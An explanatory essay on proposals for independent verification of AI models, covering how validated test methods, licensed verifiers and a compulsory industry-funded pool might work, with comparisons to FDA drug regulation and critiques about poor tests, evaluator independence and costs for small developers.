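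The paper gives no exact rule for deciding when a question is ready. Its closest model is the "scientific foundation review" used in forensic science, in which experts examine the evidence for a method, what the method can show and the conditions that affect it. A measurement institute such as NIST could run validation studies and supply shared test materials. Each verifier would then justify its choice of method, and the body that licenses verifiers would decide whether the justification was adequate. At first, that body could check only expertise and quality management. Once validated methods existed, verifiers would have to use them to keep their status.

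All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in demand for evaluators. But the disclosure rule would sometimes require evaluators to admit that they cannot do what a client wants.

Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to supply evidence and leave the decision to regulators, courts, insurers and purchasers. Drug companies have a strong reason to pay for a method because drug law bars them from selling a product without the required evidence, whereas under this proposal a missing method leads only to a statement in a report. A developer might even prefer that a difficult question never have a ready method, since some obligations would then never take effect. The paper makes "insufficient evidence" a valid finding so that a company cannot pass by withholding information, but it does not decide whether a company with that finding may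 release its model.

A strict default would not guarantee that companies pay for the missing studies either, as the EPA's restrictions on carbon nanotubes show.

### Requiring a poor test

Critics of early requirements worry that a law will make a bad test permanent. Once companies have built their procedures around it and regulators have years of results, both have reasons to keep it. A required test can also give false reassurance. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but these did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Kalkar and colleagues fear that commercial evaluation could similarly shrink to a checklist.

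But regulators do replace poor measures. Limits on X-ray exposure, for example, switched from being based on skin reddening to being set in roentgens within six years of that unit's adoption. Lawmakers can make replacement easier by requiring evidence that a test is valid without naming a particular test in the law. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

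Different jurisdictions could also try different methods. Carpenter and Ezell worry that strict international uniformity would keep regulators from learning from such variety. European drug regulators long accepted cheaper trials and less detailed data than the FDA did, but they eventually moved towards the American approach rather than weakening it. But results from different tests are hard to compare, so countries that experiment would still need to run some tests in common.

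Waiting for mature methods is also risky. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach could fail if the most severe harm came first and left no way to recover. That is a good reason to require the reliable tests now and fund work on the others, as the verification proposal would.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

AI developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators and often pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over what those evaluators may publish. They also cite a concern that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles and think alike about risk. Thinking alike could distort measurement even if everyone is honest, because evaluators who share the developers' assumptions may all leave out the same hazard.

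Kalkar and colleagues propose making companies pay into a compulsory fund. An administrator independent of the companies would choose the verifier and pay for completed stages of work regardless of the result. Part of the money would go to repeating evaluations, and another part to proficiency tests and reusable methods. AI measurement mostly lacks a steady source of money for tools that no single company wants to buy, and the fund would provide one.

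One model for the proposed fund is the system of fees that drug companies pay the FDA, which AI Now treats as a warning. Such fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, according to a 2022 estimate. The agency negotiates them with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it has used the money and whether it has met its deadlines. AI Now argues that this gives the companies leverage over their regulator. The proposed fund would avoid part of the problem by giving companies no role in governing it, but Congress or a state would still have to set the fees despite strong lobbying. Doing without fees can make reviews slow, as it has in the FDA's biomarker programme.

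Public bodies can also depend on industry for knowledge. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA relies on outside experts in new fields, where companies may employ most of the people who understand the technology. It describes a scandal in which the consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while helping drug companies sell opioids. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it let developers write its tests because nobody else knew how.

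### Delay and concentration

Rigorous testing is slow and expensive, which favours large companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which limits competition and steers research towards profitable drugs. If AI evaluation became as expensive, a few developers might supply nearly all the evidence about which tests work. Researchers would then know little about how those tests perform on other companies' models.

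The cost depends heavily on who develops the tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main costs of approval come from the experiments, not from the regulator's decision. A small developer could hardly pay for its own laboratory trial with beginners, but it could probably afford to run a written test that a public body had already checked against such trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements and more support for small companies with few users, and Kalkar and colleagues propose sliding-scale fees.
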